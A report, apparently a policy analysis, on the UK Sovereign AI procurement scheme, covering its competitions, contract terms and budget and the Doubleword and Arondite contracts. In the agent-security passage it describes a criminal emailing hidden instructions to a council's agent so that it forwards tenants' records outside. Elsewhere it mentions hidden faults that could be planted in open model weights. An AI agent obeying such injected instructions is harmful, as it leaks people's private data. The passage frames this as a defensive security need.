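The Sovereign AI scheme partly answers the complaint, because it pays companies for trials they might otherwise run unpaid. But it funds them only as far as a demonstrator, and other parts of the Ministry of Defence want something more finished. FRONTIER, for example, is a programme worth about £100 million, with first contracts expected to total about £8 million. In its notice for the programme, the ministry ruled out proposals to develop new capabilities, as well as demonstrations that run only on stand-in systems. A company with a successful demonstrator may therefore have to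 find its own money to turn it into a product before such a buyer will consider it.

### What had reached the forces by December

The MoD appears to have announced only one result from the taskforce. At its public launch, Knighton said it had already sped up the arrival of new AI models for detecting things under water. He did not name the system, the supplier or the unit using it.

Before the launch, the RAF was already using AI to look for anomalies in data from its combat aircraft, and the navy was testing uncrewed vessels that steer themselves. Knighton called such uses impressive but small in scale and partly experimental. He also recalled a delegate at a defence conference in April pointing out that speakers had called for urgent action for the fourth year running.

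The taskforce is only six months old, so it is early to judge it. If its first sprints began at the launch, they will end between December 2026 and March 2027.

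## The competitions opened in August 2026

John Healey announced the scheme's first four competitions on 31 August 2026, at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina. In the UK government's press release, he and Narayan both used the phrase "first-of-its-kind", which is a stretch because British public bodies have paid small companies to develop technology for them through the Small Business Research Initiative since 2001. The new scheme differs mainly in that it is only for AI and comes with Sovereign AI's other support. For example, winners can apply to have visa costs repaid.

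### From application to contract

The scheme is open to start-ups and SMEs that are registered in the UK and build their AI there. Arondite has 80 staff, well below the limit of 250 that UK procurement law sets for an SME. The rule on Sovereign AI's page for applicants does not mention ownership, so a British start-up with American investors could apparently apply.

A company has to join a list of approved suppliers before it can submit a full proposal, according to *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (Salvador, 2026), which drew on the official competition guidance. The first deadline was 1 October, a month after the launch. Sovereign AI filled every place at its supplier briefing on 7 September, just over three weeks before that deadline.

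The Sovereign AI team, the department with the problem and independent technical experts assess the bids against published criteria. For a tool that plans when patients can leave hospital, for example, the health department should know whether wards would use it, and the technical experts should know whether it could work as described. Sovereign AI, as an investor, is probably the best judge of whether the company could sell it elsewhere.

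The technology must be between levels 4 and 8 on the technology readiness scale, which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to everyday use. The scale runs from level 1, where scientists have observed a basic principle, to level 9, where the finished product has been shown to work in normal operation. The hospital tool might be at level 4 if it worked on old records in a laboratory, and at level 8 if it was complete and had passed its tests on a real ward. The scheme therefore excludes pure research and products that a department could simply buy.

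At least half the value of each contract must go directly on research and development, which means at least £1 million for Doubleword and at least £1.55 million for Arondite. The rule makes it hard for a department to use the scheme to buy a finished product with a little research attached.

Both winners probably applied by the first deadline, 1 October, because the second was 1 December, the day before Narayan named them. If so, the assessors took about two months to choose them, and the whole process took three months from the launch. The MoD now hopes to buy software in about the same time.

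### Terms for companies with little cash

Long forms, complex requirements and tight deadlines often keep start-ups out of government work, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). The scheme sets no minimum for turnover, net assets or cash reserves, and Salvador reported that it does not require a trading history.

If a buyer required annual turnover of twice the contract's value, a start-up would need annual sales of £4 million to bid for a £2 million contract. But turnover tests also protect the buyer, because a company without reserves may fail partway through the work and leave a department with an unfinished product. The government has accepted more of that risk by dropping the tests.

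A company can also run out of cash after it wins a contract. Public bodies often pay a supplier once it has finished a stage of the work, but the supplier has to pay its staff every month. A hypothetical start-up with monthly costs of £100,000 would need £600,000 to cover the six months before its first payment. The scheme can pay upfront, but only if the company can show that it would otherwise struggle to take part.

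Contracts can be worth from £250,000 to £10 million, and Sovereign AI expects most to be around £1 million to £3 million. The upper limit is twice what officials had in mind in April. Doubleword's £2 million contract is in the middle of the expected range, and Arondite's £3.1 million contract is just above it. Doubleword has 18 months, but the government does not appear to have said how long Arondite has.

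### Who owns the results, and who may use them

Companies keep their intellectual property, but the government receives a licence to use the outputs, data and results for public-sector purposes, as Salvador reported. In the April request for information, which Stotles reproduces, officials said they wanted such rights because they had to comply with procurement law and wanted the government to retain the knowledge from the work.

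Suppose a company already sells software for scheduling hospital staff, and the scheme pays it to add a tool that predicts which patients can go home the next day. The company can sell the tool to private hospitals or to hospitals in Canada without owing the British government a share of the income. The NHS can also use the tool.

However, the April notice proposed government rights only over what a company creates during the project. If the prediction tool worked only inside the scheduling software, the NHS might still have to buy that software. Arondite's contract has the same problem, because the company is adding two capabilities to Cobalt, which it already owned. The right to use them would probably be of little use to a unit without Cobalt. The scheme is meant to give government more choice of supplier, but limiting its rights in this way could make it more dependent on a single one.

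The licence also affects what a company can later earn from the public sector. A department that already has the right to use the software doesn't have to pay for that right again. It would still need someone to host, update and repair the software, and the company that wrote it is usually the obvious choice.

### Four problems, some broader than others

The health competition is the broadest. The Department of Health and Social Care's brief could cover anything from drafting discharge letters to deciding which patients a surgeon sees first. According to its page, Sovereign AI requires "measurable system-wide efficiency gains", which are hard to show because a demonstrator might run in only two or three hospitals. A tool that saves each nurse half an hour a day on one ward may save nothing at a hospital with a different records system.

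The MoD is looking for AI that can run on vehicles and other military platforms, in the field, and with soldiers on foot in close combat. According to the competition text, there are "critical gaps in edge AI deployment now", and the forces have a high tolerance for adopting immature technology quickly. That tolerance should make trials easier to arrange, although the scheme still requires technology that has reached level 4.

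In the computing competition, the business department and ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab want to get more out of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's publicly funded AI computing capacity. AIRR includes the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers, and the government plans to expand it. Better software can partly substitute for expansion. If a program lets one chip do the work of three, researchers gain the equivalent of two extra chips without having to buy or power them. Doubleword's entry is software, but companies can also propose new hardware or ways to make different kinds of chip work together. A public computing centre that could mix chips would depend less on any one manufacturer.

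The National Cyber Security Centre's competition is the most specific. The centre wants a way to help an organisation's head of information security decide, automatically if possible, whether a particular AI agent is safe enough for a particular job. For example, a council might want an agent to read tenants' emails and update their housing records. A criminal could email it hidden instructions to forward the records to an outside address. The council's head of information security would need to know how likely the agent is to obey, and how much damage it could do with its access. An agent that could only look up library opening hours would need far less scrutiny.

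Companies can also propose ways to reduce such risks, such as monitoring what an agent does and limiting what it can access. The competition favours products that many organisations could adopt, such as those built on open-source software, which anyone may use and change. This partly conflicts with the scheme's commercial aims, because giving away more of a security tool attracts more users but leaves the company with less to sell.

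### Two competitions without a winner

By 2 December the defence and computing competitions each had a winner, but the other two, health and agent security, did not. The government does not appear to have said how many companies applied, or whether it had rejected the bids in those two competitions or was still considering them. Narayan called Arondite and Doubleword the first two winners, so more could still come from the same round.

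Both winners could already show results from the customer's own systems. A start-up with a new hospital tool may need access to patient data and a hospital willing to try it before it can show similar results.

Companies that work on the security of AI agents may soon have another source of public money. HM Treasury's October package included a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies, as part of a £60 million "National Cyber Shield". The shield is meant to use AI agents to defend computer systems. Making the agents themselves safe is a different problem, but some companies could probably do both.

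The next round opens on 7 December, and the government has said it will award further contracts, Wraight reported. The August guidance set a third deadline of 1 February 2027. If that date applies to the new round, companies will have eight weeks to apply, nearly twice as long as in the first round, though the period includes Christmas. Sovereign AI has promised more challenges over time, but its page still listed the original four after the budget rose to £180 million.

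Companies that met the 1 December deadline are presumably waiting for a decision. If the assessors take as long as before, they will choose the next winners around the start of February.

### Three budgets in eight months

The scheme's budget was £80 million in April, £100 million in August and £180 million in December. The April figure was an estimate made while officials were still designing the scheme. The later figures are both maximums. Sovereign AI writes of "up to £180 million" over the scheme's lifetime, but ministers tend to leave out "up to".

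The government does not appear to have explained either increase. The October Budget is the most likely source of the second. HM Treasury described its £60 million for Sovereign AI as money for direct investment in companies, which would leave contracts with the other £80 million of the Cabinet Office's larger figure. This is an inference from the sums, and no official statement confirms it.

The number of contracts the scheme can pay for depends on their size:

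| Average value of a contract | Contracts from £100 million | Contracts from £180 million |
|---|---|---|
| £250,000, the minimum | 400 | 720 |
| £1 million | 100 | 180 |
| £2.55 million, the average so far | 39 | 70 |
| £3 million | 33 | 60 |
| £10 million, the maximum | 10 | 18 |

At the contract sizes Sovereign AI expects, the full £180 million budget would pay for 60 to 180 contracts. It has awarded two so far. The first three deadlines are two months apart. If Sovereign AI kept to that schedule and awarded £5.1 million in every round, as it has so far in the first, it would take almost six years to spend the budget. To spend it sooner, it will have to make later rounds much larger.

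### Does an early government contract help?

Companies that win early contracts may be better than those that do not, and might have grown anyway, so comparing the two groups cannot easily show whether the contracts help.

Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong found a way round this problem in *Opening up Military Innovation*, a study of the US Air Force's research awards to small businesses. Air Force evaluators scored the proposals and funded the best. Companies that narrowly won were probably much like those that narrowly lost, so if the narrow winners did better afterwards, the award was the likely reason.

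The study also compared the Air Force's conventional competitions, in which officials specified the technology they wanted, with open ones run at the same time, in which companies proposed whatever they thought the Air Force could use. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract venture capital, and the military more likely to adopt its technology. Winning a conventional one had neither effect, but it made the company more likely to win further awards from the same research programme, so some companies became good at winning research money without selling much to the forces.

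The UK scheme falls somewhere between the two kinds. Departments choose the problems but leave companies a wide choice of solutions, especially in health and defence. In April, officials had considered a more open version, in which companies could also propose projects in any of Sovereign AI's five focus areas, but the August launch included only challenges from departments. If the American result holds in Britain, the open option would be worth reviving.

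There are good reasons to doubt that it would hold fully. An open Air Force award was typically about $50,000 at the first stage, far less than the UK scheme's £250,000 minimum, so the Air Force could try out many more companies for the same money. Its winners could also go on to sell to the world's richest armed forces, whereas the MoD is a much smaller customer and a health company may have to persuade NHS hospitals one at a time. Rathje was also an Air Force officer who had worked on its programme for start-ups, although comparing narrow winners with narrow losers leaves less room for an author's views to affect the result.

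The evidence on the Small Business Research Initiative comes from Britain but is weaker on cause and effect. David Connell reviewed the initiative for the government in 2017, in *Leveraging Public Procurement to Grow the Innovation Economy*. He thought it valuable for young companies but found that departments used it unevenly, and he recommended more central funding. He studied how the initiative worked, so his review cannot show how the same companies would have done without their contracts.

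Connell's point about departments still matters. Sovereign AI now has a central budget for research contracts, so a department can take part without paying for the research. But it would have to fund any later purchase itself, and the old reluctance could return then.

Sovereign AI could in time collect better evidence by keeping the assessors' scores and following the companies that narrowly lost. It could then repeat the Air Force comparison, though even 180 contracts might be too few to reveal a small effect. Arondite and Doubleword are poor tests of the idea of government as a first customer. The Royal Navy was already paying Arondite, and Doubleword already had free computing time on a public supercomputer, so either company might have done well without the scheme.

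### No promise to buy

Each contract pays only for what Sovereign AI calls "pre-commercial R&D", so a company can fulfil its contract and still never sell the product to government.

The government does not promise to buy a product before its trial because the technology is still unproven. It said at the launch that companies would have the chance to turn "a promising prototype into technology with a proven customer". If a department promised to buy the product beforehand, the trial would have little purpose. The promise would also be unfair to other suppliers, because the winner of a £2 million research contract could end up with a £50 million order that its rivals had no chance to bid for.

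Governments can offer more than this without agreeing to buy products that might not work. In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to buy a product if it meets a standard set beforehand. In 2009, donors pledged $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. The method works best when success is easy to define. Doubleword's target of halving the cost of each unit of AI output might serve as a standard, but writing one for AI that improves the working lives of NHS staff would be much harder.

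Without a promise, the months after a successful trial can be dangerous for a small company. The payments stop, but the department may need a year to find the money and run a new competition. In the meantime, a start-up that has hired ten engineers for the project must find another customer or an investor, or lay some of them off.

In the April notice, officials asked for demonstrators with "a clear route to commercialisation" with public or private customers, so they expected companies to look beyond the department that tested their product. That is easier for Doubleword, because banks, retailers and universities all want cheaper AI, than for Arondite, whose software is for armed forces. If the MoD decides not to buy it, most of Arondite's other possible customers are foreign governments.

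## Doubleword: from tests in July 2026 to a contract in December

Doubleword won its £2 million in the computing competition, which aims to get more out of the UK's public AI supercomputers. Researchers from University College London and the University of Oxford founded the company in 2021. Doubleword lists its founders as Meryem Arik, now chief executive, and two inference researchers, Jamie Dborin and Fergus Finn. The company sells software for running AI models inside an organisation's own systems.

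The best evidence for what Doubleword can do is a test it ran on Isambard-AI in July 2026, using computing time from Sovereign AI. With different settings and some repaired code, the same four chips produced three times as much text.

### Why inference costs what it does

Suppose an official asks a language model to summarise a two-page letter in 300 tokens. The model first processes the letter, in a stage known as prefill. This stage is quick because all of the text is there from the start and the chip can work on every token at once.

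Writing the summary, or decoding, takes longer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again to produce the next. It runs 300 times, and each time the chip must fetch the weights it needs from memory.

A chip that serves one person at a time spends most of its time waiting for memory. Finn reports in *Throughputmaxxing* that an Isambard-AI chip can fetch about 4 trillion bytes a second and do up to 583 trillion calculations a second. That is about 146 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. In the model that Doubleword tested, most weights take up half a byte, and using a weight for one token takes two calculations, a multiplication and an addition, so a chip serving one person does only about four calculations per byte.

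The solution is to serve many people at once. The chip fetches a weight and uses it for everyone's next token before fetching another. Similarly, a coach costs about as much to drive with one passenger as with 50.

To write each new token, the model refers back to the earlier text. The software saves the results of its earlier calculations in the KV cache, short for "keys and values", so that it doesn't have to repeat them every time. Every request has its own cache, which grows as the text gets longer. When the caches fill the chip's memory, new requests have to wait, even if the chip has computing capacity to spare.

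The cost of a token therefore depends on the hourly cost of the chips and on how many tokens they produce in an hour. Doubleword's engineers can do little about the hourly cost, but in July they increased the number of tokens produced per hour by fitting more requests into memory and calculating faster.

### Three runs on four chips

Isambard-AI sits in what look like four large shipping containers joined together, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. It has 1,362 nodes, each with four Nvidia GH200 chips. It was the world's 11th most powerful supercomputer in November 2025 and the 15th a year later, as Salmon (2026) noted in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*.

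Doubleword used a single node, less than a thousandth of the machine, to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model has 284 billion weights, which would take up about 142 gigabytes at half a byte each. One chip has only about 100 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model has to be spread over several chips.

Each request in the test contained 1,024 tokens of random text and specified an output of 1,024 tokens. Doubleword sent more and more requests at once until the caches filled the memory.

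Doubleword began with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. vLLM had no recommended settings for this kind of node, so the company started from the settings for a machine with eight newer chips and adapted them. With this standard setup, the node generated 5,856 tokens a second.

The first improvement was to the attention step, in which the model refers back to earlier text. The standard setup divides the attention work for each request among all four chips. In many models, each chip can then keep a different part of the cache. But DeepSeek's models compress the cache into a single shared record that cannot be divided this way, so each chip had to keep a full copy.

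Doubleword instead gave each chip its own share of the requests, so that each chip stored working data only for those requests. Every chip now needed a complete copy of the weights for the attention step, but these are small compared with the rest of the model. Each chip also did many of the small calculations for only a quarter of the requests. Output rose to 12,802 tokens a second. Doubleword also let vLLM use 95% of each chip's memory, up from 92%, which may account for some of the gain.

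The second improvement was to the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores most of its weights as 4-bit numbers, which are small and imprecise. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate with these directly, but the older chips in Isambard-AI cannot, so the software has to convert the weights first. vLLM converted them to 16-bit numbers, although the chips can handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast.

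Faster arithmetic helps only when a chip's speed is limited by calculation rather than memory access. This is rare when a model like DeepSeek-V4-Flash is generating text. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means it is divided into many parts and each token uses only a few of them. A chip therefore has to handle many requests at once before there is enough work for each part to make calculation the limit. Finn put the threshold at about 1,300 simultaneous requests, and the test used up to 2,752.

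Finn said that using less precise 8-bit arithmetic should not make the answers worse, because DeepSeek had also converted these weights to 8 bits while training the model. The 16-bit version was more precise than it needed to be.

For the new arithmetic, Doubleword used code called Humming, from the Chinese company Ant Group. Humming did not work on these chips until Doubleword's engineers fixed a bug that left out a scaling step. The fix slowed the code down, so they retuned it. Output rose by another 38%, to 17,634 tokens a second.

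### From tokens per second to pence

Doubleword reported speeds but not costs. At 5,856 tokens a second, a node writes about 21 million tokens an hour. If the node cost £10 an hour, a million tokens would cost about 47p.

| Setup | Output tokens a second | Millions of tokens an hour | Cost per million at £10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5,856 | 21.1 | 47p |
| Each chip has its own requests | 12,802 | 46.1 | 22p |
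| The same, with 8-bit arithmetic | 17,634 | 63.5 | 16p |

The £10 is invented, but the proportions hold at any price. Tripling the speed cuts the cost of a token by two-thirds.

Electricity is a small part of that cost. Finn found that software limits each chip to about 530 to 570 watts. Four chips use about 2.2 kilowatt-hours in an hour, which would cost 55p at 25p per kilowatt-hour. Most of the £10 would pay for the machine, which costs nearly as much when it is idle.

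The calculation also assumes that the node is busy day and night. If officials used it at full capacity for 40 hours a week and left it idle for the other 128, a million tokens would cost about 66p, more than the standard setup costs at full use. A government that hosts its own models therefore needs work for them at night, such as reading through a backlog of old planning files.

### A test of volume

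The company ran the test itself, on one model, with made-up requests. Real requests could cost more or less. A 50-page report might contain 30,000 tokens rather than the test's 1,024, so the chips would take longer to process it and could serve fewer people at once. But thousands of requests from one department might begin with the same instructions, and the software could then process those instructions once and reuse the result, which it couldn't do with the random text in the test.

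Finn's post also includes no scores for answer quality. The argument about DeepSeek's training is good, but repaired code can contain new mistakes, and a department would want to compare answers before and after the change.

The test also prioritised volume over response speed. In the second run, 2,752 requests shared 12,802 tokens a second, or fewer than five each, so a 1,024-token answer would have taken nearly four minutes. That delay is fine for the planning files but would annoy an official waiting at a screen.

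Running the same model for one user at a time is faster but costs more per token. In *2x GH200 for LLM inference, Part 2*, the blogger dnhkng reports about 106 tokens a second on two GH200 chips, half an Isambard-AI node. At that speed, the same answer would take ten seconds. But at £5 an hour for the two chips, a million tokens would cost about £13, roughly 80 times as much as in Doubleword's best run. Most services will want a speed and cost between the two.

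### Fifty per cent of what?

Doubleword hopes to cut the cost by 50%, but neither the Cabinet Office nor the competition text gives the baseline for that cut. The baseline matters a great deal, because in July the company had already cut the cost by 67% compared with vLLM's standard setup.

| Possible starting point | Cost per million tokens | Target after a 50% cut | Speed needed on one node | Reached in July? |
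|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setup | 47p | 24p | 11,712 tokens a second | Yes |
| July result | 16p | 8p | 35,268 tokens a second | No |
| What departments now pay other suppliers | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Cabinet Office writes that the 50% cut "builds on" the July work, which suggests a further halving. If so, the target is demanding.

Finn's measurements give an idea of how demanding this is. After both improvements, the node took about 78 milliseconds to write one more token for every request. Calculations in the experts took 30 of those milliseconds and ran at only 30% of the speed the chips should allow. Passing data between chips took about 11 milliseconds when it could have taken three. Preparing numbers for the calculations took another 13, only about two of which were spent moving data. If Doubleword got all three down to the minimum, the total would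 fall by half, to about 39 milliseconds. No real program reaches the minimum everywhere, so the company will probably need more than one node to achieve the rest of the speedup.

It has already started on that. One method uses some machines to process prompts and others to generate responses, so that engineers can tune each for its job. Another spreads the model's experts over many more chips, leaving each chip more room for caches. Both can considerably improve performance for the money, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*.

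Isambard-AI makes the second method difficult. The usual software for it needs the chips to start network transfers themselves, which the machine's Slingshot network does not allow. As Finn explains in *UCCL-EP*, a newer program has the chip write a short instruction to ordinary memory, where the computer's main processor reads it and starts the transfer. The data still goes directly from the chip. In one test on Amazon's network, which has the same limitation, this program raised output by 40%. Doubleword was still adapting it for Slingshot when Finn wrote.

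The standard setup also keeps getting faster. In the months after DeepSeek-V4's release, developers of SGLang, a rival to vLLM, made the model run five times as fast on Nvidia's newest chips without slowing its responses, according to PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang*. A department could get some of the saving by waiting for free updates.

It might also get some from AI. Finn began the July post with a study in which AI agents tried to speed up inference. They often matched vLLM's default settings but did worse than a simple automatic search for better settings. At best, the settings found by that search made inference nearly three times as fast as the defaults. Finn did not expect people to keep their lead over the agents for long. The study also suggests that default settings are easy to beat, though no search through settings would have fixed the bug in Humming.

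Rising chip prices can also offset the engineers' savings. Rents for Nvidia's H100, which performs about as well as the chips in Isambard-AI, rose by 40% in five months, according to Doubleword's *Bringing Up DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD MI300X* (2026). If Doubleword halved the chip time needed for each token while rents rose by 40%, the cost per token would fall by only 30%. The company had run the same model on chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, partly to escape the shortage.

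By June, NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* had already made a much bigger claim, crediting Doubleword with inference on Isambard-AI at 90–95% below the cost of other leading providers. NVIDIA, which made the machine's chips, did not name those providers or give their prices. It also credited Doubleword with compressing the KV cache to a quarter of its size without losing information, and with loading models 70 times faster. Fast loading matters to a government that wants many models available but cannot keep them all in memory.

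The public will be able to judge the result in 2028 only if Doubleword and the government publish the starting cost now, along with the model, the request length and the longest acceptable wait.

### His Majesty's Token Service

Doubleword calls its 18-month project His Majesty's Token Service, a name modelled on those of bodies such as His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service. In its post of the same name, the company said the first tests would run on the AI Research Resource, including Isambard-AI, as Wraight reported.

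The project will also help government compare open models hosted in Britain with closed ones hosted overseas. Both kinds will do real government work, and the comparison will cover cost, speed, energy use and the quality of the results. Arik said the service "gives government a real choice of models".

This may be the more useful half of the contract. Public rankings of AI models mostly use exam questions and coding problems, which do little to show whether a model can sort letters to a council. A department could take 500 old letters, remove the names, have several models answer them and ask experienced staff to mark the answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

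Costs will be awkward to compare, because a closed model has a list price while the cost of a hosted one depends on how busy its computers are. Only a closed model's supplier can measure its energy use, so the government will have to ask for the figures or estimate them. Doubleword also makes its money from running open models, so it has an interest in the outcome. It would be fairest for officials to choose the tasks and mark the answers while Doubleword supplied the technology.

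Government has hosted models before, and *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025), by a data scientist at the Department for Business and Trade, describes how to do it. Companies also sell similar services. IT Brief UK reported that Argyll offers open models in UK data centres, running at up to 400 tokens a second on systems from the American company SambaNova. Doubleword therefore has to be cheaper or better than services government can already buy.

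If the trial succeeded, the government would also have to buy or rent other computers for a permanent service, and the trial cannot show what they would cost. The AI Research Resource is for research, and its users are public researchers, universities and smaller companies, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Salmon reported that an official evaluation found the resource had enough capacity in its first phase, but that demand was starting to approach the limit, partly because of Sovereign AI's start-ups. If departments ran their everyday work on Isambard-AI, they would take computing time from people who study heart disease and air pollution.

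### A Chinese model on American chips

The case for hosting models in Britain became much clearer in June. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the model that Knighton had praised at London Tech Week, the company switched it off for every customer in the world. The US government had issued an export order barring foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic chose not to try separating its users by nationality. "Someone else holds the off switch," wrote Hazell (2026) in *UK Sovereign AI*. Hazell works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI.

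DeepSeek could not switch off a copy of V4-Flash running in Britain, or see the letters and case files that departments put into it. The company released V4 in April under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change the model freely.

But hosting doesn't change who made the model. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and DeepSeek decided what V4 was trained on and how it should behave. If the Foreign Office used it to summarise a dispute over Taiwan, the summary would never leave the building, but it might still lean towards Beijing's view, and a busy reader might not notice. Someone could also have hidden a fault in the weights that appears only in rare circumstances. Publishing the weights lets researchers test for such problems as often as they like, but they can't tell what billions of numbers do just by reading them.

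The government could choose a model from elsewhere. Doubleword already runs Nemotron 3 Super, an American open-weight model made by Nvidia with 120 billion weights. British alternatives are mostly small or unfinished. Flower Labs' *Lizzy-7B* (2026) describes a model built in the UK with seven billion weights, about one-fortieth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Locai Labs and the cloud company Civo plan a family of British models with up to 256 billion weights, according to News in the Channel's *Project Mercury*, but they have signed only a memorandum of understanding. Cosine, another company with time on Isambard-AI, is training a large model for writing software and hopes to deliver it in late 2026.

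Even British developers often start from Chinese models. Literal Labs, in Newcastle, used Isambard-AI to make Whittle, a two-gigabyte model based on Alibaba's Qwen (Business Matters, *Newcastle AI lab Literal Labs shrinks Alibaba model to 2GB with Whittle*, 2026). A writer from Locai advises Britain to "swallow the ego" and build on Chinese and other open models, since DeepSeek V4 is only a few months behind the best closed ones (joeward1995, *Someone just pressed the off switch on the future*).

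Isambard-AI's American chips would keep working even if Nvidia stopped selling to Britain, but the country will need new ones. In June the government set aside £400 million for specialised chips and promised to spend £150 million of it on new inference chips if they perform well enough. The next supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, due in 2030, will use chips from different makers. Doubleword says it wants to write software that runs on any of them, which would make it easier to include British chips.

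Narayan argues that sovereignty does not require owning everything. In June, Hazell summarised the minister's argument as saying that the UK needs enough leverage to make its own choices. By that standard, a Chinese model on American chips in a British data centre can count as progress, provided the government could replace either. The arrangement is better suited to routine work with private data, where the main risk is a leak, than to advice on China policy, where the main risk is a slanted answer.

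If DeepSeek stopped publishing its weights, the last version that departments had would soon be out of date. V4.1 came out in September, two months after Doubleword's test, and it manages its cache differently, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026). Doubleword will have to redo some of its tuning for each new model. The government is therefore paying in large part for the skill to do this, which is harder to own than software.

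### When a cheaper token saves money

Halving the price of a token halves the bill only if people use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do when something becomes cheaper. A council that pays for AI to summarise complaints might, at half the price, also have it draft replies and check every reply twice. The council would then use more than twice as many tokens and spend more.

The consultancy Technopolis expects Britain's total demand for AI computing to grow too. Its study for the government, which Salmon described, forecasts a rise from 33–40 billion GPU hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, roughly a thirtyfold increase. If government use grew as fast and each token cost half as much, its bill would be about 15 times as high.

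A higher bill can be worth paying if the council's extra checks prevent mistakes that would have cost more to put right. But the Cabinet Office put "cut government costs" in the title of its announcement, and a lower cost per token does not guarantee lower government costs.

If the cost of running models fell by 50%, the government would recover the £2 million after running models that would otherwise have cost £4 million. At £10 an hour per node, £4 million pays for about 46 nodes for a year, or 3% of Isambard-AI. At July's 16p per million tokens, it pays for about 25 trillion tokens.

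For much office work, the quality of the model matters far more than the price of its tokens. Suppose a hosted open model uses 10,000 tokens to draft a letter, at 16p per million, and a closed model uses 3,000, at £8 per million. The open model's draft costs 0.16p and the closed model's costs 2.4p. An official's time at £24 an hour costs 40p a minute, so the saving disappears if the cheaper draft takes even four seconds longer to correct.

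The calculation changes when no one reads each answer. A department searching 20 million old records for one kind of error might use 2,000 tokens on each, or 40 billion in all. If these were all output tokens, they would cost about £6,300 at July's price and £320,000 at £8 per million. Jobs like this can also wait until the evening, so they suit the setup that gave Doubleword its best result, in which the model handles many requests at once but answers each one slowly.

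## Arondite: software for switching between AI models

Unlike Doubleword, which will run its models in a data centre, Arondite has to make models work on hillsides and small boats, where a data centre may be out of reach. It also has to fit them into software that soldiers and marines already use.

Will Blyth and Rob Underhill founded Arondite in London in December 2023. Blyth, the chief executive, is a former British Army officer who has also worked for Palantir, an American data company, and Helsing, a German maker of drones and military AI. Underhill, who runs the technology side, was a lead engineer at BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, and then the founding engineer of Garrison Technology, a cyber security company, according to Startups Magazine.

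Arondite grew to 80 staff in 2026, which was fast but slower than planned. Its targets in September 2025 implied about 100 by the end of this year, according to Calibre Defence's *Arondite announces plan to invest £100 million in the UK*. The company also plans to invest £100 million in Britain and £35 million in Norway, each over five years, which is far more than it has raised. Investors had put in about £9 million by May 2025 and added $30 million (roughly £22 million) on 7 December 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UK defence AI startup Arondite raises $30M Series A led by HV*. The rest of the money will have to come from sales or later investors.

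HV Capital, the German firm that led the new round, has also backed ARX Robotics, which makes military ground robots. That is a small conflict of interest, because Cobalt's appeal depends on it treating every manufacturer's equipment alike.

In December 2025 Arondite agreed to develop naval systems with Babcock, an engineering company that maintains many of the Royal Navy's ships. Babcock's concept, ARMOR Force, combines crewed ships with uncrewed vessels on and below the surface. Cobalt would connect them and give commanders a single view from ship or shore. *Arondite and Babcock partner to move the British Royal Navy closer* (Biggs, 2025) reports that the companies had begun design work that June and were already running sea trials.

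The Royal Navy's contract for the Commando Force followed in November 2026. The MoD has said only that it is a multi-million-pound deal, but *Britain Bought the Glue* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Arondite told a trade publication it was worth about £6 million. That would be about twice the £3.1 million from Sovereign AI. Norwegian units will test Cobalt with the commandos, which helps to explain why Arondite chose Oslo for its first foreign office, but Norway has not committed to buying the software.

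### What Cobalt does on a patrol

Resilience Media noted in a profile of Arondite that drones and sensors from different makers often cannot exchange data, so their operators have to switch between separate tools. For example, eight commandos watching a coast road in northern Norway for a mobile missile launcher might have roadside microphones, a small quadcopter, a long-range drone and an uncrewed boat, each from a different company. Without shared software, one commando might read a position off the microphones' screen and call it out to another, who types it into the drone's controller.

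With Cobalt, the job might go like this:

1. The microphones pick up a heavy engine at 3am. Cobalt converts their report into a common format and marks the place on a map that the whole unit can see.
2. The boat is too far away to take a closer look and the quadcopter's battery is low, so Cobalt suggests the long-range drone. A marine agrees, and the software converts the order into commands that the drone accepts.
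3. An image-recognition model finds a vehicle in the drone's video. Cobalt compares its position with the microphones' report and shows one vehicle on the map instead of two.
4. A language model drafts a short report for headquarters. The commander reads it, watches the video and decides what to do.

The details are invented, but the functions match published descriptions. Biggs says Cobalt's uses include mission planning, combining data from several sensors and supporting decisions. Calibre Defence describes one person operating several machines at once. Arondite says people keep the final decision.

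Manufacturers can also link their products directly. On a British exercise in Kenya in 2025, an ARX ground robot sent a target's position to a command post, which used a Helsing strike drone against the target, according to Cranny-Evans (2026), in *RAPSTONE*. Direct links work well for two products, but 50 products make 1,225 possible pairs. Even if only a tenth of those pairs needed a link, engineers would have more than 120 to build and maintain. If every product connects to Cobalt instead, 50 connections are enough. Arondite says it has more than 50 such connections working and adds new ones every week.

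The army's 16 Air Assault Brigade, which specialises in parachute and helicopter operations, got Cobalt through RAPSTONE, a taskforce that buys new technology for the army quickly. Nexithon Technologies reported that the brigade ran the software for six weeks on Exercise Rhino Titan, with more than 2,000 soldiers and 400 networked devices in the field. An infantry battalion on the same exercise, in Germany, tested sensors and weapons linked by AI software, according to the British Army's *Irish Rangers find and strike further and faster*, though that software was not necessarily Cobalt.

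An exercise of this size is good evidence that Cobalt can run across a brigade, but weaker evidence that the software helps. The Ministry of Defence promises that commandos will make decisions "much faster", but Nexithon Technologies points out that the ministry has published no measured improvement. A fair test would time the same patrol with and without Cobalt and count the wrong decisions each time.

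### What the £3.1 million buys

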